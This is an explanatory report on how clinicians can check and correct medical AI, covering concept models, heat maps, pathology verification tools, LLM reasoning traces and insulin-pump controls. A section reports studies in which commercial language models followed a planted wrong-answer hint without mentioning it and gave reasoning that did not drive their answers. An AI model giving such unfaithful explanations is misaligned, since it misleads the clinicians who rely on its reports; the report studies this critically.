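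| Collection | Harm avoided by worst-case training | Useful gain lost | Net increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private hospital set | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| BUSI | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| BUS-BRA | 0.039 | 0.073 | 0.034 |

Worst-case training reduced gains by about twice as much as it reduced harm. An increase of 0.034 means the probability given to the right diagnosis was about 3 per cent lower in relative terms. Worst-case training did worse in all 21 comparisons, which included models trained on other collections or on several at once.

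That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the 21 comparisons share patients and models, and Lai and colleagues call them related views of one study. The models also recognised the concepts poorly. On BUS-BRA, always guessing the most common value would have beaten them on every descriptor. In cases where the model trained on the average got most descriptors right, the two kinds of training showed no clear difference in loss. On 146 BUS-BRA patients set aside for a final test, worst-case training again did worse, but the difference could have been due to chance.

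The shared starting prediction also matters, because when the models made their own predictions, those with worst-case training ranked lesions slightly better before any corrections (an AUROC of 0.728 against 0.714 on BUS-BRA, for example). A hospital where doctors rarely make corrections might reasonably prefer those models.

Lai and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment of Verghese and colleagues. The penalty reduced the share of harmful orders by 39.5 percentage points, close to the 39.9 originally reported. But it also raised the loss for all 80 concept lists, and nearly all of the increase was present before the first correction. The penalised models looked safer to correct largely because they started from worse predictions. When Lai and colleagues instead shrank the unpenalised models' response to corrections, typically to about an eighth of its original size, the worst harm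 was the same as with the penalty and the loss was lower.

With the penalty, 45 per cent of orders were harmful, compared with 61 per cent with the shrunken response. The penalty lowered the probability given to the right species by only about half a per cent, and accuracy hardly changed. At 1 and 3 per cent of the strength that Verghese and colleagues used, it still achieved 10 and 28 per cent of its full reduction in the worst harm, with no measurable loss after partial correction. Such penalties may still be useful, but the audit shows that a maker who advertises "fewer harmful corrections" should also have to report the useful gain, and the loss before and after correction.

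### Making an existing model correctable

Most medical models on the market go straight from image to result. Koh and colleagues describe how a developer can convert one into a concept model by resizing a layer to have one unit per concept, then retraining the network on images with concept labels. This requires access to the model's weights and a lot of labelling. They also tried to read the concepts out of a finished standard network without retraining it, but the readings were less accurate, with an error of 0.68 compared with 0.53 in the concept models. Even an accurate reading would not show how to change one concept inside the network without affecting the others.

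Thapa and colleagues added a concept layer to an ovarian-ultrasound model without retraining its image network. They use a single linear formula to convert the numbers that the network produces just before its final step into the form used by BiomedCLIP, a public model trained on about 15 million medical images with accompanying text. They then use the converted numbers to predict 34 concepts, such as solid parts within a cyst, and compute the diagnosis from these concepts.

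The corrections used in the final retraining may not be true of the patient, because a program selects them by whether they produce the right diagnosis. For each wrong diagnosis, the program looks for the smallest set of concept changes that corrects it. It tries "present" and "absent" for the most influential concepts and stops as soon as the diagnosis is right. Specialists reviewed predictions and changes on a separate group of patients, and a manufacturer using this method would need a similar check on the cases that go into training.

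A concept model that worked well elsewhere may do badly on a hospital's own images. He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Test-time Improvement for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, say that correcting concepts by hand does not consistently help with images from a new source, and instead adjust whole concepts for the site. They run a few local images with known diagnoses through the model and look for concepts whose scores differ too much from those seen in development. If a concept is off for more than half of the diagnoses, they set its score to zero. If it is off for fewer but normally points to a particular diagnosis, they double its score.

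With four images for each of two diagnoses, this method raised one skin model's accuracy on the new images from 65.7 to 70.3 per cent and lowered it on the original ones by less than a point. Ordinary retraining with twice as many images reached 69.7 per cent on the new images but lowered accuracy on the original ones by 14 points. The method did less well than retraining on blood cells photographed with different equipment. It raised one model's accuracy from 37 to 55 per cent, while retraining reached 76 per cent but sharply lowered accuracy on the original images.

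Site-wide adjustments can also interfere with corrections for single patients. If the software applies the site's multiplier after a doctor has edited a concept such as "pink cytoplasm", a multiplier of zero cancels the edit and a multiplier of two doubles it. The screen should show which concepts the site has switched off or amplified, and a doctor's own entry should probably override the adjustment.

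All of these methods require access to the inside of the model, so the maker has to build them in. But if the product reports its findings as scores, a hospital could fit its own f to those scores using past patients with known diagnoses, since f can be as simple as a weighted sum. The hospital would then have a second, correctable result alongside the maker's, and would be responsible for testing its own result.

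### Corrections from people who make mistakes

All of these clinical experiments used labels from a dataset to simulate a clinician's corrections. The quality of the labels varied. Lai and colleagues had two experienced readers describe each lesion independently, with a senior reader to settle disagreements. The knee labels came mostly from a single radiologist. For the glioblastomas, a segmentation program had outlined the tumours, so the volumes treated as correct were also software output. Yet each experiment treated its labels as the truth, and none simulated how fatigue, time pressure or the model's first answer might affect a clinician's corrections.

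Corrections help only if the doctor is more accurate than the model on the findings they choose to change. A doctor who corrects a yes-or-no finding whenever they disagree with the model ends up replacing all of its answers with their own. If the model judges 90 per cent of margins correctly and the doctor 80 per cent, these corrections double the error rate from 10 to 20 per cent.

Skirzyński and colleagues simulated such a doctor with their robots. The model started at 84.5 per cent accuracy.

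| Who corrects | At most one concept | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who is always right | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| An expert who is right 80% of the time | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| A language model that is right about 80% of the time | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |

The fallible expert helped most by correcting a single concept, chosen because it was likely to change the result. Further corrections undid part of the benefit. In the shadowing example, by contrast, the danger was stopping too early. Whether correcting too much or too little is the greater danger depends on how accurate the doctor is compared with the model and on how closely the findings are linked, so a maker can't settle on one instruction, such as "check everything", without testing it.

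The language model was right as often as the expert overall, but its corrections made the classification of the robots slightly worse. Its mistakes were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the feature that most often needed correcting, while the expert's were spread evenly across features. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped the two sets of answers about knees, the benefits of the two sets of corrections swapped too. Doctors' mistakes are probably also concentrated on the features that software most often gets wrong, because a blurred margin is hard for both to judge. A simulation with evenly spread mistakes may therefore make corrections look more useful than they would be in a clinic.

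When Wu and colleagues deliberately entered false findings into the skin model, its accuracy fell surprisingly little, from 73.9 per cent to 70.6 per cent at worst, and to 72.3 per cent with all 18 findings false. They take the fall as proof that the findings drive the diagnosis, but such a small drop with all 18 false suggests that the diagnosis depended mainly on something else. The model also has concepts for images taken with a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and it may have relied more on these. Its weak response to false findings limits the harm from a doctor's mistakes, but also makes it harder for a doctor to change the diagnosis by correcting findings.

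Real physicians tested Rhino-Cyt, the nasal-cell program, but the test did not measure whether their edits improved the results. A hospital could check whether correction helps in practice by having several radiologists correct the model's findings on the same past cases, without seeing the final diagnoses, and comparing three results for each case: the model's own, the radiologist's own and the corrected one. If the corrected result is no better than the radiologist's unaided diagnosis, correcting the model took time without improving on what the radiologist could do alone.

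## Seeing the steps between input and result

As with a list of findings, a system may or may not compute its result from the outline on a scan, coloured overlay or written reasoning that it shows.

### Steps, by-products and accounts

A step is an intermediate output that the system uses to compute its result. The cancer map in the prostate software is a step, because the software gets the boundary by applying a threshold to the map. A by-product is an output that the same system produces but does not use to compute the result, such as a list of findings that a network predicts alongside the diagnosis. An account is an explanation that the system, or a second program, produces after the result. Many heat maps and written justifications are accounts.

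Only a step is faithful by construction, and it can still be incorrect. A map that misses half a tumour is faithful if the software draws the boundary from it, and a doctor who notices the gap knows that the boundary is wrong too. An account can be unfaithful even when every fact in it is true and the diagnosis is right, because the model may have relied on something else. For this reason, *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) warns evaluators not to include faithfulness in their scores for correctness or completeness.

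Agreement between a displayed step and a result is weak evidence that the step determined the result, since both come from the same patient's data. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) checks for agreement twice, before and after an edit to the intermediate output. Suppose a program's diagnosis fits its own list of findings in 95 of 100 cases. Someone then edits each list so that a different diagnosis should follow, and only 40 cases fit both before and after the edit. In the 55 cases that fit only before the edit, the list did not determine the diagnosis, even though the two had matched.

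An edit of this kind also needs a control, because some models change their answers after any edit. The protocol in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs an edit that should alter the answer with a rewording that should not. Hospitals can adapt these ideas to test a closed product.

| What the screen shows | Test with outside access | What a good result looks like |
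|---|---|---|
| A step | Edit the step, and separately make a harmless edit | The result changes with the real edit and stays put with the harmless one |
| A by-product | Compare past cases in which it was right with cases in which it was wrong | The system's results are worse where the by-product is wrong, so it can serve as a warning |
| An account | Change the part of the input that the account gives as the reason | The result changes more than it does when something else in the input changes |

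A hospital can test a step only if the product accepts an edited version of it. Otherwise, the hospital has to rely on the maker's description of how the parts fit together.

### From tissue map to referral

The best-known medical system with a visible step is a 2018 system from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London and Google's DeepMind. It reads optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which are cross-sectional images of the retina's layers. The editorial *Advances in treatment and diagnosis of vision impairment* describes two neural networks. A segmentation network marked signs of disease on the scan to produce a tissue map. A classification network used the map to give a diagnosis and a referral recommendation: urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation. The recommendation was based on the most urgent diagnosis on the scan. The system covered more than 50 eye conditions and matched or outperformed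 clinical experts.

The design splits one opaque calculation into two smaller ones, with a readable tissue map in between. An ophthalmologist can check this map against the scan. If the scan shows fluid under the retina and the map shows none, the referral is based on a mistake, and the doctor can discount it without knowing anything about the networks' weights. But the map does not show why the segmentation network labeled one patch as fluid and another as healthy tissue, or how the classification network weighed fluid against other signs.

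Later systems have used the same plan for narrower tasks. *iERM* grades the severity of epiretinal membrane, a thin layer of scar-like tissue on the retina. It segments the scan, then assigns the grade. It did better than an ordinary network that went straight from scan to grade, both on its developers' own data and on two outside collections, and its results were comparable to those of retinal specialists. The glioblastoma model that computes response to treatment from tumour volumes and the concept models also use this two-stage design.

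Buyers of a two-stage system should ask whether its second network receives the original scan as well as the map. If it does, the scan is a side channel, like those in some concept models, and the network can reach a diagnosis without using the map. A maker could test for this by erasing the fluid from some maps while leaving the scans as they are, then report how often the referral changed.

### Two kinds of heat map

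Pathology software often cuts a slide into small patches, scores each patch for tumour and colours the slide by score. This is one of two things people call a "heat map". *Lessons Learned from Designing an AI-Enabled Diagnosis Tool for Pathologists* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes how a pathologist can derive a diagnosis for the whole slide from such a map. The colours show the model's own decisions, so the map is an intermediate step in any result that the software computes from them.

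A saliency map is an account of a model's result rather than a step towards it, because a separate method produces the map after the model has reached the result. The strongest reason to doubt these maps is that they look reassuring even for untrained models, as Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring report. If an untrained network's map looks as sensible as a trained network's, that appearance must come from the image or the method, so a radiologist cannot use it as evidence of what the model has learned.

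A highlighted patch also does not show what the model recognised in it. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, see the same limitation in LIME and SHAP, two common methods that do not need access to a model's internals. They warn that users may assume the model reasons like a human when it is using a crude shortcut.

A hospital can test a saliency map by covering the highlighted area and running the image again. Suppose covering the highlighted patch lowers the model's estimated probability of pneumonia from 80 to 50 per cent, while covering an equally large patch elsewhere in the lung lowers it only to 78 per cent. The map has then identified an area that affects the model's result. If covering either patch lowers the probability to 75 per cent, the highlighted area affects the result no more than the other one, and the map is no use to the radiologist.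 A grey box can change the result by itself because it makes the image unlike anything in the training data, so the comparison needs several control patches and many images.

### Checking a slide at several levels

Even a faithful map may be too detailed to check. In *Verification Staircase*, Lindvall and Molin (2020) considered showing pathologists the model's decision at every pixel, but rejected the idea because hardly anyone could verify and correct that many decisions. Their software estimates the share of a tumour's cells that have a brown-stained membrane. A costly cancer drug should be effective if that share is above 50 per cent and might work if it is between 1 and 50 per cent, but should not be offered if it is below 1 per cent.

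If the software reports only "3 per cent", the pathologist has to accept the figure or count the cells by hand. Lindvall and Molin call this a verification cliff. A model's accuracy typically varies from case to case, with most cases near the average and a long tail in which it does worse or fails completely. The cliff therefore wastes many usable results, because a pathologist who could see a few wrong cells could correct them without recounting the rest.

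Their alternative is a staircase of levels between which the pathologist can move:

1. Look at the percentage and its confidence interval. If it fits the look of the tissue and lies far from a cut-off, accept it.
2. Look at groups of similar-looking patches and reclassify a whole group at once, for instance if the model has mistaken normal cells for tumour.
3. Open a group and move individual patches that don't belong there.
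4. Count by hand if the model has failed.

The software calculates the percentage by counting patches, so every correction updates the result immediately. The pathologist can see that the patches are an intermediate step in the calculation.

The software samples patches from a grid to keep the work manageable, but some cases need a very dense grid. Suppose each patch shows one tumour cell. If 30 per cent of cells have the stain, about 20 patches are enough for the 95 per cent confidence interval to lie between the two cut-offs. At 3 per cent, it takes about 280 patches to exclude a true value below 1 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent it takes about 2,300. Pathologists who tried an early version with only single-patch corrections ran into this problem, often after a lot of checking, and had to go back to counting by hand, so Lindvall and Molin added the groups.

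The software lists the groups it is least certain about first, and the pathologist stops once the groups no longer need correcting. This saves time if most of the model's mistakes are in the groups it is uncertain about. If it misclassifies an unusual stain with high certainty, those errors would be at the bottom of the list, so it would be sensible to mix in a few randomly chosen groups. Three pathologists who had not helped with the design tried the finished prototype. At first they wanted to examine single cells, and they said they would need time alone with the tool to learn its typical mistakes. They were tentatively optimistic about learning when to use each level, but nobody measured whether they learned this.

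*AI can help doctors work faster* (Söderlund Leifler, 2022) describes a later tool from Lindvall and other colleagues that helps pathologists search lymph nodes for spread from bowel cancer. The software marks several suspicious areas on the slide. If the pathologist finds no cancer in them, the sample counts as clear. The pathologist can also ignore the marks at any point and examine all the tissue as usual. Six pathologists worked faster with the tool. According to Lindvall, most users ignore the suggestions at first and come to rely on them over time. That is fine if the software rarely overlooks a tumour, but a pathologist who checks only the marked areas will not find out when it does. Occasionally examining all the tissue on cleared slides would show how often this happens.

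Impetus, a prototype by Gu and colleagues, sets its level of help according to the model's confidence. It can complete the diagnosis, fill it in for the pathologist to confirm, or leave the slide for the pathologist to examine manually. Users don't have to choose how much help to get, but the model's confident mistakes then get the least scrutiny. After sessions with eight pathologists, Gu and colleagues concluded that software for high-stakes tasks should give users the information to check its confidence. They also found that pathologists needed to see the evidence for each recommendation, not just a general explanation.

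### Reasoning traces and their summaries

A large language model produces text piece by piece, and everything it has written so far influences what comes next. Developers found that models do better on many complex problems if they write out intermediate steps before the answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. The resulting text is called a reasoning trace. Newer models produce long traces without being told to.

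A trace written before the answer may be a step in the sense used above or an account, and testing is needed to tell which. The model has the trace available when it writes the answer, but it also has the original question, just as a retina network might have the original scan, so it can reach the answer without using the trace. The answer may even be fixed before the trace begins. If the model gives the diagnosis first and the reasons afterwards, the reasons are an account.

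Commercial products often don't show the trace. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, note that common interfaces summarise the intermediate steps or hide some of them. One plausible reason is length. A trace can run to more than a hundred steps, with detours and reversals, and the experienced users surveyed for the paper found traces too long and repetitive to follow. Makers may also worry that competitors could train an imitation on full traces, as they could on embeddings.

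A summary of the trace can leave out a mistaken step or the one assumption on which the diagnosis depends, and the clinician has no way of noticing. It also limits testing, because a hospital that sees only a summary can change the question and observe the answer but cannot edit the hidden trace to see whether the answer depends on it.

### What edits to medical questions reveal

Afolabi and colleagues tested three commercial models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5, on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models had to support each reasoning step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then hid one quotation at a time and asked the question again. The answer changed in only about 10 per cent of cases.

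This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because a well-written exam case contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a careful doctor would not change their mind on losing one. Afolabi and colleagues accept that removing single steps gives only a lower bound on the steps' influence. They also report that hiding evidence corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithful reasoning. But ChatGPT had given only eight wrong answers, and all three models became slightly less accurate overall.

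Their test with hints is more persuasive. They added a line to each question naming a wrong option as correct, and the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases. Following the hint is not in itself unfaithful, since a model may treat it as information from the user, but leaving it out of the explanation is. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint, while Claude mentioned it about half the time. In a clinic, a referral letter that suggests a diagnosis could act as a hint, and the doctor would read a justification based entirely on symptoms.

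The largest medical test, *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 models. The researchers changed clinical details in exam questions, such as the patient's age, whether a symptom was present, or whether a condition was acute or chronic. When one question was changed from acute to chronic mountain sickness, a model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning traces the researchers could examine, in 72.9 per cent of cases the trace did not mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same.

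Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and, for 98.5 per cent of them, agreed that the original answer remained defensible, so leaving the answer unchanged was usually reasonable. The evidence against the traces is that only about one in ten mentioned the edit. A model might process a new detail, treat it as irrelevant and omit it from the trace, and this test cannot rule that out. In roughly 17 per cent of cases, however, the answer changed although the trace did not mention the edit, so the written reasoning left out something that affected the answer.

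Xu and colleagues also damaged the traces by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, and then had the models continue from there. In 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points, and it rose nearly as often as it fell. Accuracy would hold steady whether a model repaired the damage or ignored the trace, but in either case the answer doesn't depend on what the clinician reads. Nine models answered both with and without a trace and were about equally accurate, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points in favour of answering directly.

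Xu and colleagues call these traces "decorative", which is a narrower criticism than calling them unfaithful. A decorative trace does not drive the answer, but it may still describe the model's reasons correctly and help a reader. Most of the 14 models were small, all are now old, and every question was multiple choice. The trace might well matter more on harder problems that a model cannot solve without writing out its steps. Results were mixed for two models trained specifically to reason. Neither the answer nor the trace reflected the edit in 51 per cent of cases for one model and 80 per cent for the other.

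*A rubric landscape*, published in October 2026, still describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in the evaluation of clinical reasoning. It found no clinical study that compared a model's written reasoning with its internal calculations, although researchers have made this comparison for general-purpose models. The comparison needs access to the model's weights, so only the maker of a closed product could do it.

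### The trial with 101 radiologists

An explanation can help a doctor even if it isn't faithful. If a trace points to a lesion in the liver, the radiologist can look for it on the scan, whether or not the model used the lesion to reach its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested how the form of an explanation affects the reader. They recruited 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, who each assessed the same 20 cases (2,020 assessments in total). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MR images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis.

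The radiologists worked without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short comments, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation. The advice included any mistakes GPT-4 had made.

| Advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
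| Diagnosis only | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Five possibilities | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% for the first |
| Step-by-step explanation | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The gain of 12.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) is a fair estimate of how much this advice improved these radiologists' accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation, because asking for an explanation also changed GPT-4's diagnoses. The step-by-step advice was right in 80 per cent of the 20 cases and the diagnosis-only advice in 75 per cent, a difference of one case. That case could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point gap between the two groups. The step-by-step advice was also right in three more cases than the first diagnosis on the lists. Those three cases could raise a group's accuracy by up to 15 points,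 so they could account for the whole 9.7-point gap between those groups.

When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the step-by-step group still did better than the other two groups given AI advice. When they kept only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every format, the advantage disappeared. Accuracy was 94.0 per cent with step-by-step explanations, 95.8 per cent with lists, 89.6 per cent with the diagnosis alone and 77.6 per cent without AI. Spitzer and colleagues object that this second analysis leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. That is true, and the high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of the remaining cases, so the analysis offers little chance to see whether an explanation exposes a mistake.

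Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise bad advice, but their figures support this only in comparison with the lists. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with a full explanation as with almost none. They accepted 94 per cent of correct diagnoses when the explanation was faulty and 91 per cent when it was sound, so they may not have read the explanations closely. The cases with wrong diagnoses differed between formats, and each format had only a few, so a proper answer needs trials with deliberately wrong advice.

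The trial also cannot show that the explanations were faithful to how GPT-4 reached its diagnoses. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, GPT-4 first gives the diagnosis, metastatic eye melanoma, and then lists the findings that support it, so the explanation is an account written after the diagnosis.

### Linked steps that a user can correct

Several interfaces from 2026 break a trace into parts that people can check one at a time. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) instructs a language model to write self-contained steps, each with a goal, assumptions and an intermediate result. Labels in the text record which earlier results a step uses, and clicking a step highlights them. A user who finds a mistake in a step can comment on it. The software keeps the steps before that step, gives the model the comment, and has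 it redo the rest.

Schröppel tested this with 80 members of the public, who checked four solutions to mathematical word problems, two of them wrong. People rated the linked steps as easier to use than an ordinary trace (6.1 against 5.7 out of 7) and more useful (5.8 against 5.4). But they judged 62 per cent of the solutions correctly with linked steps and 68 per cent with the ordinary trace, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 13 of the 37 people with linked steps recognised at least one of the wrong solutions, compared with 24 of 43 in the other group. The linked version was about three times as long because every step repeats its context, and the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. Doctors checking a diagnosis might do better, but they have less time.

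Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, which automatically checks a reasoning trace for mistakes. It splits the trace into sentences and draws the dependencies between them, so that a user can see which other sentences rely on an error. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows from its premises. It also flags claims when sources conflict or are missing, which catches more errors but raises false alarms. The 16 people Chen and colleagues interviewed found the system helpful. ReasonDiag does not correct the errors it finds, and even a trace without errors may have had no influence on the answer.

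*DiagLink* (2026) shows physicians the patient's history, the relevant medical knowledge and a series of diagnostic steps, which they can edit, add to or remove. These edits at least let physicians put their own judgement into the written assessment. An edit would correct the system's reasoning only if it also changed the diagnosis that the software computes.

*NeRD* (2026) uses simulated corrections to test whether fixing a model's intermediate steps improves its diagnoses. Its model writes out the features it sees in a skin image before giving a diagnosis. The researchers took 73 cases in which the diagnosis and at least one feature were wrong, replaced the false statements with expert labels, and had the model diagnose again from the corrected text. With an average of 2.26 corrections per case, accuracy on the whole test set rose from 80.8 to 85.8 per cent. This increase represents about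 20 of the 73 cases, so most of the diagnoses stayed wrong even with every listed feature right. The test also corrected only cases known to be wrong. A dermatologist wouldn't know which cases those were and might make corrections that spoil a right diagnosis, which this test could not detect.

### Computing the decision from the stated reasons

A language model's answer may not reflect corrections to the text it is given, but ordinary software always uses its input. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses this fact in VERDICT, a program that decides whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's criteria and the patient's record into a list of conditions, such as a stage of cancer or a minimum kidney function, and marks each one as observed in the record, filled in by a stated policy, or unresolved.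 A solver, a conventional program for logical problems, then computes the decision from the list and finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse it.

The paper uses those changes as a test that works on any matching program, without access to its inner workings. If a program rejects a patient because the cancer is not at stage IV, someone rewrites the record so that it is, and the program should then accept the patient. Programs in which a language model made the decision directly passed in only 27 to 65 per cent of cases. These figures somewhat exaggerate the problem, because a clinician who checked a sample of the rewritten records found only about 80 per cent valid, so even a faithful program might have failed some tests. VERDICT is designed to always pass when the change is made to its list of conditions, but its decision can still be wrong if the language model misreads the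 rewritten record.

VERDICT was more accurate than the other programs on 363 pairs of patients and trials, with each of three language models. Its best-performing version disagreed with the official judgement 59 times. It had handled missing information differently from the official judges in 31 of these cases, and it had misread the text in only 10. A doctor can see an assumption such as "no earlier chemotherapy" in the list, change it and run the decision again. The prose explanation is a language model's account of the solver's output, so a doctor in doubt would do better to check the list.

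The patient records in these tests were synthetic and tidier than real hospital files. Clinical trials also have written criteria, which a solver can apply. Most diagnoses from a scan have no complete set of written rules, so a developer who wants a visible intermediate step has to train a model to do the calculation that follows it, as in the retina system.

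## Controls on systems that treat or talk to patients

Most of the systems described so far produce a result and leave someone else to act on it. An automated insulin pump delivers the drug itself, and a medical chatbot may question a patient before any doctor knows about the case. Once the insulin is under the skin, it is too late to correct the reading behind the dose. Controls on such systems therefore have to work in advance or very fast. Before the system acts, someone can choose a target, set hard limits or require their approval for each step. While it is running, they can pause it or take over. The system also needs a reasonably safe fallback for when it can't work normally and nobody has stepped in yet.

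### From glucose reading to dose

People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin, and extra doses, called boluses, for meals and high glucose. Too much insulin can cause seizures, unconsciousness or death, and too little for too long leads to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can also kill. Automated pumps adjust basal insulin using readings from a glucose sensor worn on the body, and some also give corrective boluses. The pumps' algorithms are mostly control formulas rather than neural networks, but the algorithms are proprietary, so patients and clinicians depend on the control interface, as they do with other closed systems.

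One widely used pump is Omnipod 5. According to Insulet's *Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System Technical User Guide* (2025), it works out a new dose every five minutes:

1. The sensor sends a reading to the Pod, a small pump stuck to the skin, which also runs the algorithm.
2. The Pod starts from an "adaptive rate", an hourly amount based on how much insulin the person has needed recently. This rate changes each time the person puts on a new Pod, which is every three days or sooner.
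3. The algorithm predicts glucose an hour ahead and compares the prediction with the person's target.
4. The Pod delivers the baseline amount, more, less or nothing.

An adaptive rate of 0.60 units an hour comes to 0.05 units every five minutes. If glucose is heading above the target, the Pod can give up to four times as much, or 0.20 units, according to a comparison chart from ADCES (2026), a US association of diabetes educators. If the last reading was below 60 mg/dL, it gives no insulin. In an example from the guide, the Pod gives none at 11:05 because the 11:00 reading was 58, even though glucose has risen to 62 by then.

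The wearer can't change the ceiling or the cut-off at 60. To the wearer, both behave like hard limits, but the screen doesn't show whether separate software enforces them or they are part of the algorithm. Neither protects against a bad sensor. If the sensor reads far too high, the Pod may give an overdose without exceeding its ceiling.

### Settings that do less than their labels suggest

The main setting that changes automatic dosing on Omnipod 5 is the glucose target, which the user can set between 100 and 150 mg/dL for up to eight different periods a day. The app also has settings for basal rates, the maximum basal rate, the correction factor (how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose) and active insulin time (how long a dose is assumed to keep working). Insulet's guide warns that changing any of these four will not affect the algorithm. Some of these settings do affect the algorithms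 on other pumps.

| Setting | Omnipod 5 | Tandem pumps with Control-IQ | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose target | Changes automatic dosing | Set range, which exercise and sleep modes narrow | Changes automatic dosing |
| Basal rates | No effect in normal automatic use | Change automatic dosing | The pump calculates its own |
| Correction factor | No direct effect | Changes automatic dosing | The pump calculates its own |
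| Active insulin time | No direct effect | Not on ADCES's list of settings that matter | Changes automatic dosing |

Clinicians can change the size of Control-IQ's automatic boluses by adjusting the correction factor. The pump gives these boluses when it predicts high glucose and has already raised basal insulin to its maximum. Each is 60 per cent of a full correction, calculated from the factor the user has set, according to a patient guide from Cambridge University Hospitals. If glucose is 100 mg/dL above the level the pump corrects to, and no earlier insulin is still working, a factor of 50 makes the full correction 2 units, and the pump gives 1.2. Lowering the factor to 40 makes the full correction 2.5 units, and the pump gives 1.5. *Therapy Settings Associated with Optimal Outcomes for t:slim X2 with Control-IQ Technology* suggests that the correction factor may be the most effective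 setting to adjust on that pump. People with more aggressive factors spent more time in the healthy glucose range, though people who choose such settings may differ in other ways.

Changing the correction factor affects automatic dosing on a Tandem pump, but on Omnipod 5 it makes no difference to the next automatic dose. It may affect later doses, because the factor still changes the boluses that the user requests. Those boluses count towards total daily insulin, which determines the adaptive rate of the next Pod. Insulet's short guide for clinicians therefore describes the effect of bolus settings on automatic delivery as indirect. Glucose readings from the night after a change are a poor way to judge its effect on automatic delivery.

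The maximum basal rate setting is more worrying because it sounds like a safety limit. It is one on the twiist pump, where the algorithm can raise basal insulin only up to the maximum the user has programmed. On Omnipod 5, the setting applies only in Manual Mode. A parent who lowers it after a child's glucose drops at night may believe they have capped the automatic doses, but the change doesn't affect those doses, whereas raising the glucose target would reduce them.

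The displayed setting can also differ from the value the system uses. On another system, CamAPS FX, the user can set an active insulin time of two to eight hours, but the algorithm learns its own value and does not use the displayed one, according to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*. Makers could prevent much of this confusion without revealing any formulas by putting the settings that affect automatic dosing on one screen and labeling the rest "boluses and Manual Mode only".

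A setting that works can still have too narrow a range for some users. *Impact of Omnipod 5 automated insulin delivery on continuous glucose monitoring metrics* found that 61 per cent of users had chosen the lowest target then available, 110 mg/dL. Users in that group who wanted more automatic insulin had no direct way to request it. Insulet has since added a target of 100 mg/dL, but only in the United States.

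People who cannot adjust a system directly sometimes enter false inputs to change its output. The MiniMed 780G does not let users override the bolus it suggests, and *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* notes that some may enter a false amount of carbohydrate to get the dose they want. ADCES warns that this makes low glucose more likely. The iLet, a pump with almost no settings, has users announce each meal as usual size, larger or smaller, and does not let them give a bolus by hand. A false announcement on the iLet does longer-lasting harm because the pump uses announcements to adapt later doses.

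### Pausing, taking over and falling back

The Omnipod 5 insulin pump has no pause button in its automated mode. To stop the insulin, the user has to cancel the exercise setting if it is on, switch to Manual Mode through a menu, and pause the insulin there. The controls are in the app, but the Pod keeps dosing when the phone is out of range. Someone who has left the phone at home can't switch modes but can still remove the Pod.

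Stopping is not a safe state for an insulin pump, because a long interruption can lead to ketoacidosis. For exercise, the app instead offers an Activity setting that reduces automatic insulin and raises the target to 150 mg/dL. The setting ends automatically after a chosen time of up to 24 hours, so nobody has to remember to restore normal delivery. However, it doesn't change the target in the bolus calculator, so a person who eats just before a run will get the usual dose suggestion for the meal.

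For the same reason, most pumps go on delivering some insulin when they lose the sensor's signal.

| Pump | Without sensor readings | If the readings don't come back |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives the adaptive rate or the programmed basal rate, whichever is lower | Continues like this until the user switches to Manual Mode |
| Tandem with Control-IQ | After 20 minutes, gives the programmed basal rates | Continues like this |
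| MiniMed 780G | Gives a steady rate chosen by the algorithm | Changes to manual mode unless the user enters a blood glucose value in time |
| iLet | Doses from blood glucose values that the user types in | Stops delivering insulin after 72 hours |

Omnipod 5's fallback guards against overdoses. If the Pod had already paused insulin when the signal failed, the pause lasts up to an hour in total, and then delivery resumes at the lower of the two rates.

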